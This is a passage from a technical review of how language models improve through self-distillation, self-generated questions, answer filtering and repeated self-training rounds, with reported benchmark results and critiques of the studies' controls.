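Reference solutions are expensive, so *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a program that checks whether the final answer is right. The check provides at most one bit of information, so the model has to find the correction itself.

At first, the model barely improves when it revises its answers using feedback. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 59.6% of AIME 2024 questions correctly, and 60.7% after it received the verdicts and revised its answers. The first phase therefore teaches the model to revise. The model answers 10,000 questions once each, then writes three revisions of every answer, rephrasing the right ones and starting over on the wrong ones. The researchers keep about 6,000 sequences that end in a right answer. The model learns to write the revision when given the first attempt, and to write the whole sequence,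 including any mistake, when given only the question.

In the second phase, the student answers 9,000 more questions once each. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the first phase, with the student's full attempt and the verdict in its prompt. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and programming:

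| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| First phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

The abstract's gain of "at least 10%" is in percentage points. Rejection fine-tuning uses only selection, as the model answers each question four times and trains on the correct answers. It produced 43% of the full gain for Qwen and 54% for Olmo, so revision and token-level training together added about as much as selection did.

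The budgets were nearly equal. Rejection fine-tuning used 60,000 generated answers and about 222 million tokens, while the two phases used 49,000 answers and at most 225 million tokens. But the two phases used 19,000 questions and rejection fine-tuning used 15,000, which may explain a little of the difference.

Without the first phase, the second raised Qwen's average only to 51.4. A verdict in the prompt seems to help little when the model can't act on it. Filtering the revisions also matters. In a side experiment on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, an untrained model solved 41.0%. Training on its unfiltered revisions raised this to 52.9%, and training on revisions that had passed a check raised it to 63.0%. Training on checked first attempts gave 55.2%, so revising added 7.8 points and checking the revisions added 10.1.

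The second phase also makes answers shorter. After the first phase, Qwen's answers to AIME questions averaged 8,458 tokens, more than twice their original length. After the second, they averaged 3,518, slightly below the original, and were more accurate.

On wrong answers, the two copies disagree mainly at a few tokens. He, Kaur and colleagues suggest this is because the verdict lets the teacher locate the mistake, but those tokens may not be the mistake. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examined a similar teacher on science questions and found that its corrections were often larger on the valid steps before an error than on the error. That teacher was not trained in revision, so He, Kaur and colleagues' teacher may do better.

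They also tested whether an improved student makes a better teacher. Once progress had stopped, they replaced the frozen teacher with the current student and continued training. Accuracy on problems like those in the training set rose by at least three more points and was still rising when the run ended. This is a promising sign that gains can compound, but it comes from one update of one model on one test. The student was also only slightly better than the old teacher at revising answers, with 73.6% of its revised answers correct on AIME compared with 71.7% for the teacher.

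### Suppressed uncertainty

A model with the solution in its prompt has little need to try alternatives or double back. Kim and colleagues counted ten words that often mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in answers to the same 100 problems:

| Added to the problem | Right answers | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
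| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after it was fine-tuned on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt. The score fell only to 51.0% when the model was trained instead on 800 correct answers written without help. The first set had taught the student to write as if it had been given the solution, even when it hadn't. A verifier that checks final answers would have accepted both sets.

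The same problem appeared in on-policy training. Kim and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, using a method close to that of Zhao and colleagues. With thinking on, the DeepSeek model lost about 41% of its AIME 2024 score, Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% and Qwen3-8B lost 12%. Leaving the reasoning out of the reference solution reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing words were a cause or only a symptom by penalising the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is reasonable evidence that suppressing uncertainty does harm, but the shorter answers could also explain the drop in accuracy. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only slightly.

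The variety of questions matters too. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its score on those problems and made its answers up to eight times shorter. Its scores on other problems fell, and they fell most when it had trained on the fewest. Limited variety may explain why similar methods had done well elsewhere. One success was in chemistry, with only six main types of question. Another was on LiveCodeBench, where the same 131 problems were used for both training and testing, a flaw Adhinarta and colleagues also found.

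These results can partly be reconciled with Zhao and colleagues'. When Kim and colleagues copied the setup with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B improved early and then declined, so a short run with a well-chosen checkpoint would show a gain. He, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a similar method for longer. With thinking on during training, its AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 63.7%. With thinking off, its average over Zhao and colleagues' three tests fell by 0.8 points, whereas they had reported a gain of 2.4.

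The two groups disagree more sharply about updating the teacher. In Kim and colleagues' runs, even slow updates shortened the answers further and lowered accuracy more, probably because a student trained to sound certain becomes a teacher that sounds even more certain. In Self-Distillation Zero, an update helped. One possible reason is that its teacher sees only whether the answer was right and has to work out the correction, while a teacher given a full solution can follow that solution. Another is that Self-Distillation Zero used models that write fairly short answers, which have less exploratory reasoning to lose.

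### Attempts to repair the teacher

Later work confirms that informed teachers can disrupt reasoning, making uncertainty words rarer in some models' answers and more common in others'. *Purified OPSD* (2026) reports that the standard method cut the number of these words from 73,000 to 40,000 in Qwen3-8B's answers but raised it from 71,000 to 115,000 in those of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing the part of the training signal that comes from the reference kept both counts near their starting levels. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), the standard method made such words more common in Qwen3-4B's answers, and wrong answers contained more of them than right ones. A model may express more doubt on problems it can't solve, so adding these words back would not necessarily help.

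*E²-OPSD* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the increases. Some of the teacher's guidance depends on having read the answer, so the student can't fully learn it, and the loss keeps pushing the student to spread its probability more widely. The suppression may come from forks, positions where several continuations would work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that informed targets suppress the choices at these positions, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes limiting the teacher's influence at the tokens where the student is most uncertain.

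Another approach is to change the teacher. When the student's answer is right, *VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher towards the student at the 16 or so tokens where the two disagree most. The average scores of the three Qwen3 models were 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 points higher than those Zhao and colleagues had published. Ding and colleagues didn't rerun that baseline, and they chose the best checkpoint for each test, so the two smaller gains may be noise.

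The comparison of rules for Qwen3-8B is more informative. The standard method scored 64.8. Adapting the teacher only on right answers, about 60% of the total, gave 66.9, compared with 65.6 for a random 60% of answers and 64.5 for only wrong answers. Selecting right answers therefore helped even when the selection applied to the teacher's training instead of the student's.

The adapted teacher also mentioned the reference solution less often, in 48% of its responses instead of 63%. Students can pick up this habit and cite a solution they have never seen. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) target both this habit and the loss of reconsideration by adjusting the teacher's internal activity while it scores the student. The rates of both behaviors returned to the untrained model's levels, and accuracy on AIME and HMMT was higher than with the standard method.

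### A teacher with more computation

A teacher can also gain an advantage without any extra information. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a teacher by running one block of consecutive layers twice, with the same weights. The student runs every layer once and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on answers the student generates. After each round, the researchers build a new teacher from the improved student. The extra computation produces a better target, and training stores part of the benefit in the student's weights, much as a game-playing model can learn from better moves found by search.

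The method still uses very little outside information, which comes from the up to 1,100 questions with known answers that the researchers use to choose which block to repeat. A model with 28 layers has 406 possible blocks, so the choice conveys less than nine bits per round, whereas a reference solution can run to thousands of tokens for every question. The method worked almost as well with only 200 labelled questions.

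On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 42.3% to 79.6%. Much of this gain probably comes from the model reaching an answer sooner, since the test allowed only 400 tokens of thinking. A teacher with ordinary layers and an instruction to be concise raised the score to 76.7%.

Giving both teachers that instruction and training for one round isolates the effect of the repeated layers. On MATH-500, a harder test, the repeated layers added 8.2 points for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but nothing for Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, they added nothing for Qwen3-4B.

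Repeated rounds helped most when the limit on thinking tokens was tight. With 128 tokens, Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score rose from 33.8% after the first round to 50.9% after the sixth. A control whose teacher used ordinary layers and had no special instruction reached 26.4%. With 400 tokens, the rounds after the first added 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues also compared Qwen3-1.7B's final students with the first looped teachers at six limits. The students scored higher at all six, although they ran each layer only once.

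## Where the questions come from, and how much they matter

Most of the loops described so far began with questions that people had collected or with human-written rules for generating questions. A model can also write its own questions, which makes the question pool part of the loop. Papers on such systems often credit their gains to "diversity", which can mean more distinct questions, questions of a suitable difficulty for the current model, or varied answers to the same question.

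### Two ways to reward a question writer

In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues start with two copies of a base model and no questions at all. One copy, the question writer, gets a prompt asking for a new, competition-style mathematics problem. The other, the solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the question writer earns

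reward = 1 − 2·|p − ½| − (size of the question's cluster) / (size of the batch)

with a minimum of zero. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The last term penalises repetition. Software puts questions with similar wording into clusters, so if 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25.

The two copies take turns training. The question writer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The researchers keep the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps with the majority-voting reward, and nothing outside the model checks the labels.

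*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to write the questions and solve them, and uses Python to check both. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The software rejects programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs when run twice. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The question writer gets 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate, but nothing if the solver always or never succeeds.

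| Share of the solver's answers that count as right | R-Zero reward, before the penalty | Absolute Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula's reward is highest for questions that the solver almost never gets right. This makes sense when Python supplies the answer, because one success in ten is then a real success. In R-Zero, an answer that wins with two votes out of ten is probably wrong, so rewarding moderate difficulty is safer. But R-Zero's reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones, since both split the vote.

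### What training the question writer added

R-Zero and Absolute Zero each also trained a solver on questions from a question writer that was not itself trained. The R-Zero scores average seven mathematics tests, and the Absolute Zero scores give equal weight to mathematics and programming.

| System and model | Start | Untrained question writer | Trained question writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
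| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

Training the question writer accounts for between a fifth of the gain (Absolute Zero) and nearly three quarters (R-Zero with OctoThinker-8B). The R-Zero figures may be too high. Huang and colleagues discuss the untrained question writer alongside R-Zero's first round, and if the run with the untrained writer lasted only one round, it should be compared with the 4B model's first-round score of 48.1. Training the question writer would then have added about three points instead of five. In Absolute Zero, the "untrained" question writer still changes because it shares its weights with the solver.

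Distinct questions mattered at least as much as well-judged difficulty. Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's 4B model scored 45.8, barely more than it did with the untrained question writer. The full system scored 49.1 in the same comparison. Absolute Zero's prompt includes some of the question writer's earlier questions and an instruction to write something different. Removing those examples lowered the score from 46.8 to 43.8, and limiting the questions to predicting outputs lowered it to 43.3. Leaving the question writer untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

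Much of the total gain may not depend on the questions. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on human-written problems with known answers, it scored only 0.6 points higher than with R-Zero. This could mean that self-written questions are nearly as good as human ones, or that a base model improves quickly on almost any reasonable mathematics problems because it has yet to learn how to use what it knows. Absolute Zero's final score of 46.8 nearly matches that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. OctoThinker-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 20.2% to 41.5% after training on mathematics questions from the untrained question writer, and to 40.9% with questions from the trained one. A jump that large on a test of general knowledge looks more like a model learning to present its answers properly than gaining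 knowledge.

### Harder questions, less reliable labels

R-Zero's question writer did make its questions harder. To measure this, Huang and colleagues took the 4B solver from the end of the first round and tested it on each round's questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o supplying the answers. It got 59% of the first round's questions right, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. The labels got worse at the same time:

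| Round | Score, two models | Right labels (GPT-4o) | Right labels (Gemini) | Score, one shared model | Right labels, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The first round gained 5.5 points, and the total gain reached 6.5 by the third round before the fourth lost 2.6. The two judges' estimates of label accuracy differ by up to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both estimates fall steeply.

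When one model both wrote and answered the questions, its labels were less accurate in every round than when separate models did, and its score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Label accuracy alone doesn't determine when a model stops improving. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving in the third round with only 49% right. Wilson and colleagues found that scattered wrong votes largely cancel out, which helps explain how a model can learn from such labels.

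Absolute Zero's larger models kept improving for longer than R-Zero's 4B solver, which was already declining at step 60. On programming questions like those in their training, the 7B and 14B versions of Absolute Zero were still improving after 200 steps, although a 3B version had levelled off. An obvious explanation is that Absolute Zero gets correct answers from Python, but the two systems also differ in their questions, models and batch sizes.

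### Later question writers

Several systems from 2026 keep R-Zero's basic structure but change how they choose questions. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the reward for split votes and the repetition penalty, and adds a diagnosis of what the solver needs to practise. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree with one another. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reduces computation by estimating difficulty with a probe, a small predictor that reads a model's internal activity in a single pass, so the solver doesn't have to attempt every candidate question many times. A question writer can learn to produce questions that the probe overrates, so questions that the probe rated highly but the solver failed become negative examples for the next probe.

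These systems can hold difficulty steady for the solver for a few rounds. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a 4B model that answers questions about images using tools trained for three rounds. The solver's reward rose within each round and dropped at the start of the next, when the updated question writer produced harder questions. The question writer's reward climbed throughout the first round, but nearly all of the improvement came from formatting, as the share of outputs with no usable question and answer fell from 30% to 17%.

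In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), the question writer's reward rose and then settled at a lower, positive level. The paper attributes this to the solver improving and old questions becoming too easy. That is plausible, but reward curves are weak evidence that the questions are good. R-Zero's reward, for example, depends only on how the votes split, so it can stay high while the labels get worse.

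The questions can be more informative. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), the question writer starts from a short text about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015. In the first round it asks for the hurricane's name and the number of crew lost, both of which are in the text. By the third round it asks whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure, which the solver can answer well only after finding other documents. This is a much better question, but no program can mark the answer.

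### Varied answers to the same question

A team can also collect more answers to the same questions. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the project whose questions Lee and Liang used, found that sampling more solutions per problem can help as much as adding new problems. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) cites this result, but extra solutions made little difference in its own experiments. Gurung and colleagues argue that this is because ordinary samples tend to be variations on one approach.

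Their remedy is to have the model choose its approaches before it writes any solutions. In one version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lists several approaches to a programming problem with a probability for each. In the other, it builds a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, and picks separate paths through it. The model then writes one solution per approach, with that approach as an instruction in its prompt, and trains on the solutions with the instruction removed.

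The 1,833 training problems were ones that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows results on similarly hard problems from LiveCodeBench and another programming test, OJBench:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Right answers from 4 ordinary attempts | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Right answers from 64 attempts at temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Right answers from 4 approaches in a tree | 1.4 | 15.5 |
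| Wrong answers from 4 approaches in a tree | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Right answers from 4 listed approaches | 1.8 | 17.5 |
| Wrong answers from 4 listed approaches | 1.1 | 14.8 |

The 64 attempts at high temperature solved 379 of the training problems, and the four approaches from the tree solved only 155. Yet training on the correct answers to those 155 problems gave nearly twice the pass@64. Neither the number of questions nor the correctness of the answers can explain this, so the way the model produced the answers must have mattered. Variety is the most likely reason, but planning may also have helped, because a solution written with a plan in the prompt may be better organised, much as the informed teachers in the previous section gave better guidance.

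The result for wrong answers is more surprising but less certain. Nearly every training problem had wrong answers, but at most a few hundred had right ones, so the wrong answers covered many more questions. Gurung and colleagues controlled for training-set size in a different task, planning the next passage of a story, and measured how often at least one of eight plans reached a set standard. A model trained on good varied plans succeeded for 10.6% of passages, compared with 7.5% for one trained on the worst of the varied plans and 6.8% for one trained on good ordinary plans. With the sizes matched, quality clearly mattered, and bad but varied plans kept little of their advantage over good ordinary ones.

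The model's own varied answers also compared well with answers from a much larger model. With a higher limit on answer length, training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher gave a pass@64 of 13.4, while training on the student's own varied answers gave 20.1 (tree) and 22.8 (list). On new problems from the training collection, all three resulting models scored about 40. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning, when the model that had started with the tree-based answers reached 18.0, compared with 10.9 for the one that had started with four ordinary attempts.

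All of this concerns problems at the edge of the model's ability. Even with the higher length limit, the best of these students solved only 2.6% of the LiveCodeBench and OJBench problems on a single attempt, so the method mainly helps users who can run many attempts and have a way to check them.

### Selecting a small, varied set

A team with more problems than it needs can also select for difficulty and variety. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this using partial answers. A teacher first writes only the first 100 tokens of each answer. The researchers measure how poorly a slightly altered copy of the student predicts those tokens, treat a poor prediction as a sign of difficulty, and drop the easier problems. They then extend the remaining answers to 1,000 tokens, cluster those that should affect the student's weights in similar ways, and take equal numbers from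 each cluster. Only the selected problems get full answers.

In mathematics, 5,000 examples chosen this way matched the 89,000 in the OpenThoughts mathematics set, and 7,500 beat them by 2.5%. But Jin and colleagues also chose a teacher whose wording suited the student, so selection doesn't deserve all the credit. They ran a tighter test on medical questions, where every method picked 1,000 examples from the same finished set of answers. Their method beat the best alternative by 1.1% with one student and roughly tied with another. (In all these experiments the teacher is a separate model, so none of this is self-distillation.)

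These results fit the image study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where 125 well-chosen prompts did as well as 1,000. A small, varied pool can replace a much larger one, but once a pool is reasonably varied, choosing prompts more cleverly adds little.

### How a filter changes the questions

A correctness filter selects questions as well as answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions four times each, and the questions are like those in the first section's invented pool, half easy (70% right answers) and half hard (10%). If the team keeps one right answer per question, about 496 easy questions and 172 hard ones remain, and the hard share falls from a half to about a quarter. If it keeps every right answer, the training set has about 1,400 answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones, so the hard share falls to an eighth.

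*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found this imbalance in real training data. The researchers had models answer each of about 8,300 medical exam questions ten times and kept the answers that matched the known ones. Even the strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, got more than 500 questions wrong on all ten tries, and most of the training set came from the questions that were easiest for it.

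One way to recover some of the hard questions is to search failed attempts for a point where the reasoning had reached the right answer before going astray, cut the text there, and have the model finish. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding these answers raised the score on the medical test from 41.6% to 44.5% after one round. A more common remedy, using the known answer to guide the model's reasoning, left the score at 41.6%. The recovered answers are also shorter, which may account for part of the gain.

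Changing the number of attempts mixes causes in the same way. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the average score after one round was 64.3% when models made one attempt at each question and 67.2% when they made ten. Making ten attempts produced more answers per question and also right answers to more of the hard questions.

A filter can therefore do harm even if every answer it removes is wrong. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, trained a reasoning model on its own answers to 1,000 difficult problems, shortened where a weaker model needed less help. Only 421 of the answers were right. The students scored as follows:

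| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| All 1,000 answers | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| The 421 right answers | 43.3 | 33.3 |

Fan and colleagues explain that the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems, which contain useful habits such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The two sets differ in size as well as correctness, and a random 421 of the 1,000 answers would have been a better comparison. Size may not matter much, since cutting the set from 1,000 to 500 lowered another model's AIME 2024 score by only 2.5 points. The seven-point gap on AIME amounts to two problems. The HMMT gap is larger but no more reliable. In the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per problem, the full method scored only 32.7% on HMMT with what appears to be the same model.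 Both students did far worse on AIME than the untrained model, perhaps because the method aims for shorter reasoning.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions that combine text and images. Training without an answer filter gave an average of 55.2 on three mathematics tests, filtering by length gave 54.2, and filtering by difficulty gave 51.3. The paper attributes the lower scores to reduced diversity.

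These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that wrong answers are harmful, because they kept the number of training answers fixed, whereas the filters here made the training set smaller and easier. Removing wrong answers helps, but the net effect depends on how many hard questions are removed with them, since losing those hurts.

Three training sets would separate the two effects: the first sampled answer to every question, the first sampled answer to only those questions with at least one correct sample, and correct answers to those questions. Comparing models trained on the first two sets gives the effect of changing the pool of questions, and comparing models trained on the last two gives the effect of selecting answers. Xu and colleagues made the second comparison for images.

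R-Zero has no such control. Its filter removes questions on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little, which changes both how hard the questions are and how accurate the labels are. Without the filter, the 4B model scored 1.7 points lower in mathematics and 4.5 points lower on general reasoning tests, but it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from unsuitable questions and how much from wrong labels.

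## Why repeated rounds usually stop paying

R-Zero's 4B solver peaked in its third round, although every round brought new questions. Song and colleagues had studied the same problem in 2024 with a simpler loop. Earlier groups had noticed that self-training stalls after two or three rounds, but they had not separated the effect of selection from that of the training step. Song and colleagues separated the two by measuring the generation-verification gap, which is the gain available from selection, in every round.

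### The multi-round experiment

The experiments used four Qwen-1.5 base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the school math problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model answered every question many times, wrote a short assessment of each answer ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and trained on the answers it had accepted. The updated model then generated and assessed the answers in the next round.

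At the start, selection added between 1.8 and 4.1 points, depending on the model. Within two or three rounds it added almost nothing, and the largest model stalled about as quickly as the smallest. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gain from selection took about four rounds to disappear.

The gap shrank even faster with a different check, in which the model scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" instead of writing an assessment. For the 7B model, selecting answers this way added 7.2 points at first but almost nothing after one round. This check immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions to extremes, whereas written assessments raised accuracy a little on most questions. A large gap in the first round is therefore not evidence that later rounds will improve the model.

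Training also narrowed the range of questions that the 7B model could solve. Pass@k rose for small k from round to round but fell for large k. Song and colleagues suspected that the model was rejecting rare right answers and settling on wrong ones, so they repeated the experiment with other verifiers. Pass@k didn't fall when they used the true answers, but it did when they used the 72B model, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

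### Where accuracy stops

The hypothetical verifier from the first section passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the student copies the kept answers perfectly, and the verifier's errors are independent, so every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing. The odds of a right answer then triple each round, and accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%.

Now suppose that only 60 of 100 questions behave this way. On 20 others, the model never produces a right answer. On the last 20, it starts out right 40% of the time, but the check never catches its wrong answers. Right answers still pass only 90% of the time, so the odds of a right answer shrink by a tenth each round.

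| Round | 60 ordinary questions | 20 in a blind spot | 20 never solved | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 85.7 | 35.1 | 0 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 94.7 | 32.7 | 0 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 30.4 | 0 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 28.2 | 0 | 65.3 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 18.9 | 0 | 63.8 |

Accuracy peaks at 65.3% and then drifts down towards 60%. More rounds can't raise that peak. A better verifier would help with the errors the current one misses, but the model can't learn from the unsolved questions until it has at least one correct answer to them.

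Pass@k can also fall in this example. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer to a blind-spot question 2% of the time instead of 40%. Over five rounds, the chance of getting that answer at least once in 64 attempts drops from 73% to 54%, while single-attempt accuracy falls by less than a percentage point.

Errors in the real experiment were clearly not independent. The 7B model started at 53.2% with a gap of 4.1 points, and by the third round the gap had almost vanished. If its questions had been equally hard and its checking errors independent, the odds would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 each round, and the gap would still have been nearly 4 points in the third round. Most of the remaining errors were probably on the two stuck kinds of question.

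### Larger models have more to gain, up to a point

Song and colleagues also measured the first-round gap in models of many sizes. With one check, in which the model rates each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap, or the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves, grew with the computation spent on pretraining. They suggest that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that computation. The Qwen-2 results on GSM8K were:

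| Model | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The larger models can remove a bigger share of their errors, but they have fewer errors to remove, so beyond 1.5B parameters the gap in points doesn't grow. The relative gap doesn't always grow with model size either. It was smaller for the 7B Qwen-1.5 model than for the 4B one, and the trend disappeared in two of the three families of chat models tested.

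The paper also says that small models can't improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Its results fully support this only for the first, whose gap was negative or close to zero with every check. The other two had gaps of two to five points with some checks based on the word "Correct", but less than one point when they had to write out an assessment. These models probably lack the reasoning needed for written checks. Larger models can have the same weakness on Sudoku. A simple program can check a four-by-four grid, yet Qwen-2 7B gained nothing from checking its own answers, while the 72B model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles, had a gap of 17 points.

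Self-improvement on trivia, where the gaps were below one point, now looks less hopeless. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. This gap between recognition and recall opened partway through learning and usually closed once the model knew the fact well. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because recall faded faster than recognition. A model may therefore be able to check facts that it has half learned. However, Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to reject. They also found that blind spots can form when a fact changes, because models trained on the new version gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

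### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* argues that a model that judges its own answers receives no new information, so training can only make what it already knows easier to reach. The paper calls this sharpening, because training moves probability towards the answers the model already rates most highly. If y*(x) is the top-rated answer to question x, a student is (ε, δ)-sharpened when it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of the questions.

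In the simplest version, an answer's rating is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, often misses the most probable answer. Suppose the model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Six endings are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a 10% probability, while the answer starting with B has a 40% probability. Finding the most probable answer can therefore require a long search.

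The cost depends on how often the model already produces its top-rated answer:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of y*(x))

If that probability is 1% on every question, C is 100, and the model needs about 100 attempts to produce the answer once. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C.

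Sharpening stops producing gains once the model gives the same answer every time, because there is nothing left to select. The model's final score depends on how often its most probable answers are right. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 answers raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but raised its accuracy on GSM8K by less than 2%. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, choosing the most probable candidate didn't help.

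### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole curve. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about its first draws, and V its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking. (Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability.) The difference between them, G = S − V, drives both down over time t:

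dS/dt = −α · (kG − b)

dV/dt = −β · (kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast each one falls, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t)

where G₀ is the starting gap. Suppose b is zero, S starts 10 units above V, and S falls twice as fast. By the time they meet, S has fallen by 20 units and V by 10. A larger starting gap allows more total improvement, but each round closes part of it.

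Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation over ten epochs of training Phi-4-mini. This is weak support for the mechanism, since many curves that level off would fit about as well. The equations also assume that α is larger than β, meaning that answering improves faster than checking. If both improved equally fast, the gap would never close and the gains would never shrink. The plateau is therefore an assumption of the equations, though a plausible one. S and V measure confidence instead of correctness, so a model that had become confident in one wrong answer would appear to have improved.

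The equations also predict that a fixed amount of outside data will help equally whenever it is added. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, early, late, or evenly throughout training. The timing changed final accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. The outside answers raised accuracy on MATH by 1.2 and 3.4 points for the two models tested, but changed it by 0.1 and −0.8 points on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly more accurate than the self-trained models. All these scores are for questions in the training set.

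### When more rounds do harm

If nobody checks the outputs, repeated training can make models worse. Small errors can accumulate as each model trains on the previous one's outputs, and the resulting loss of accuracy and variety is called model collapse.

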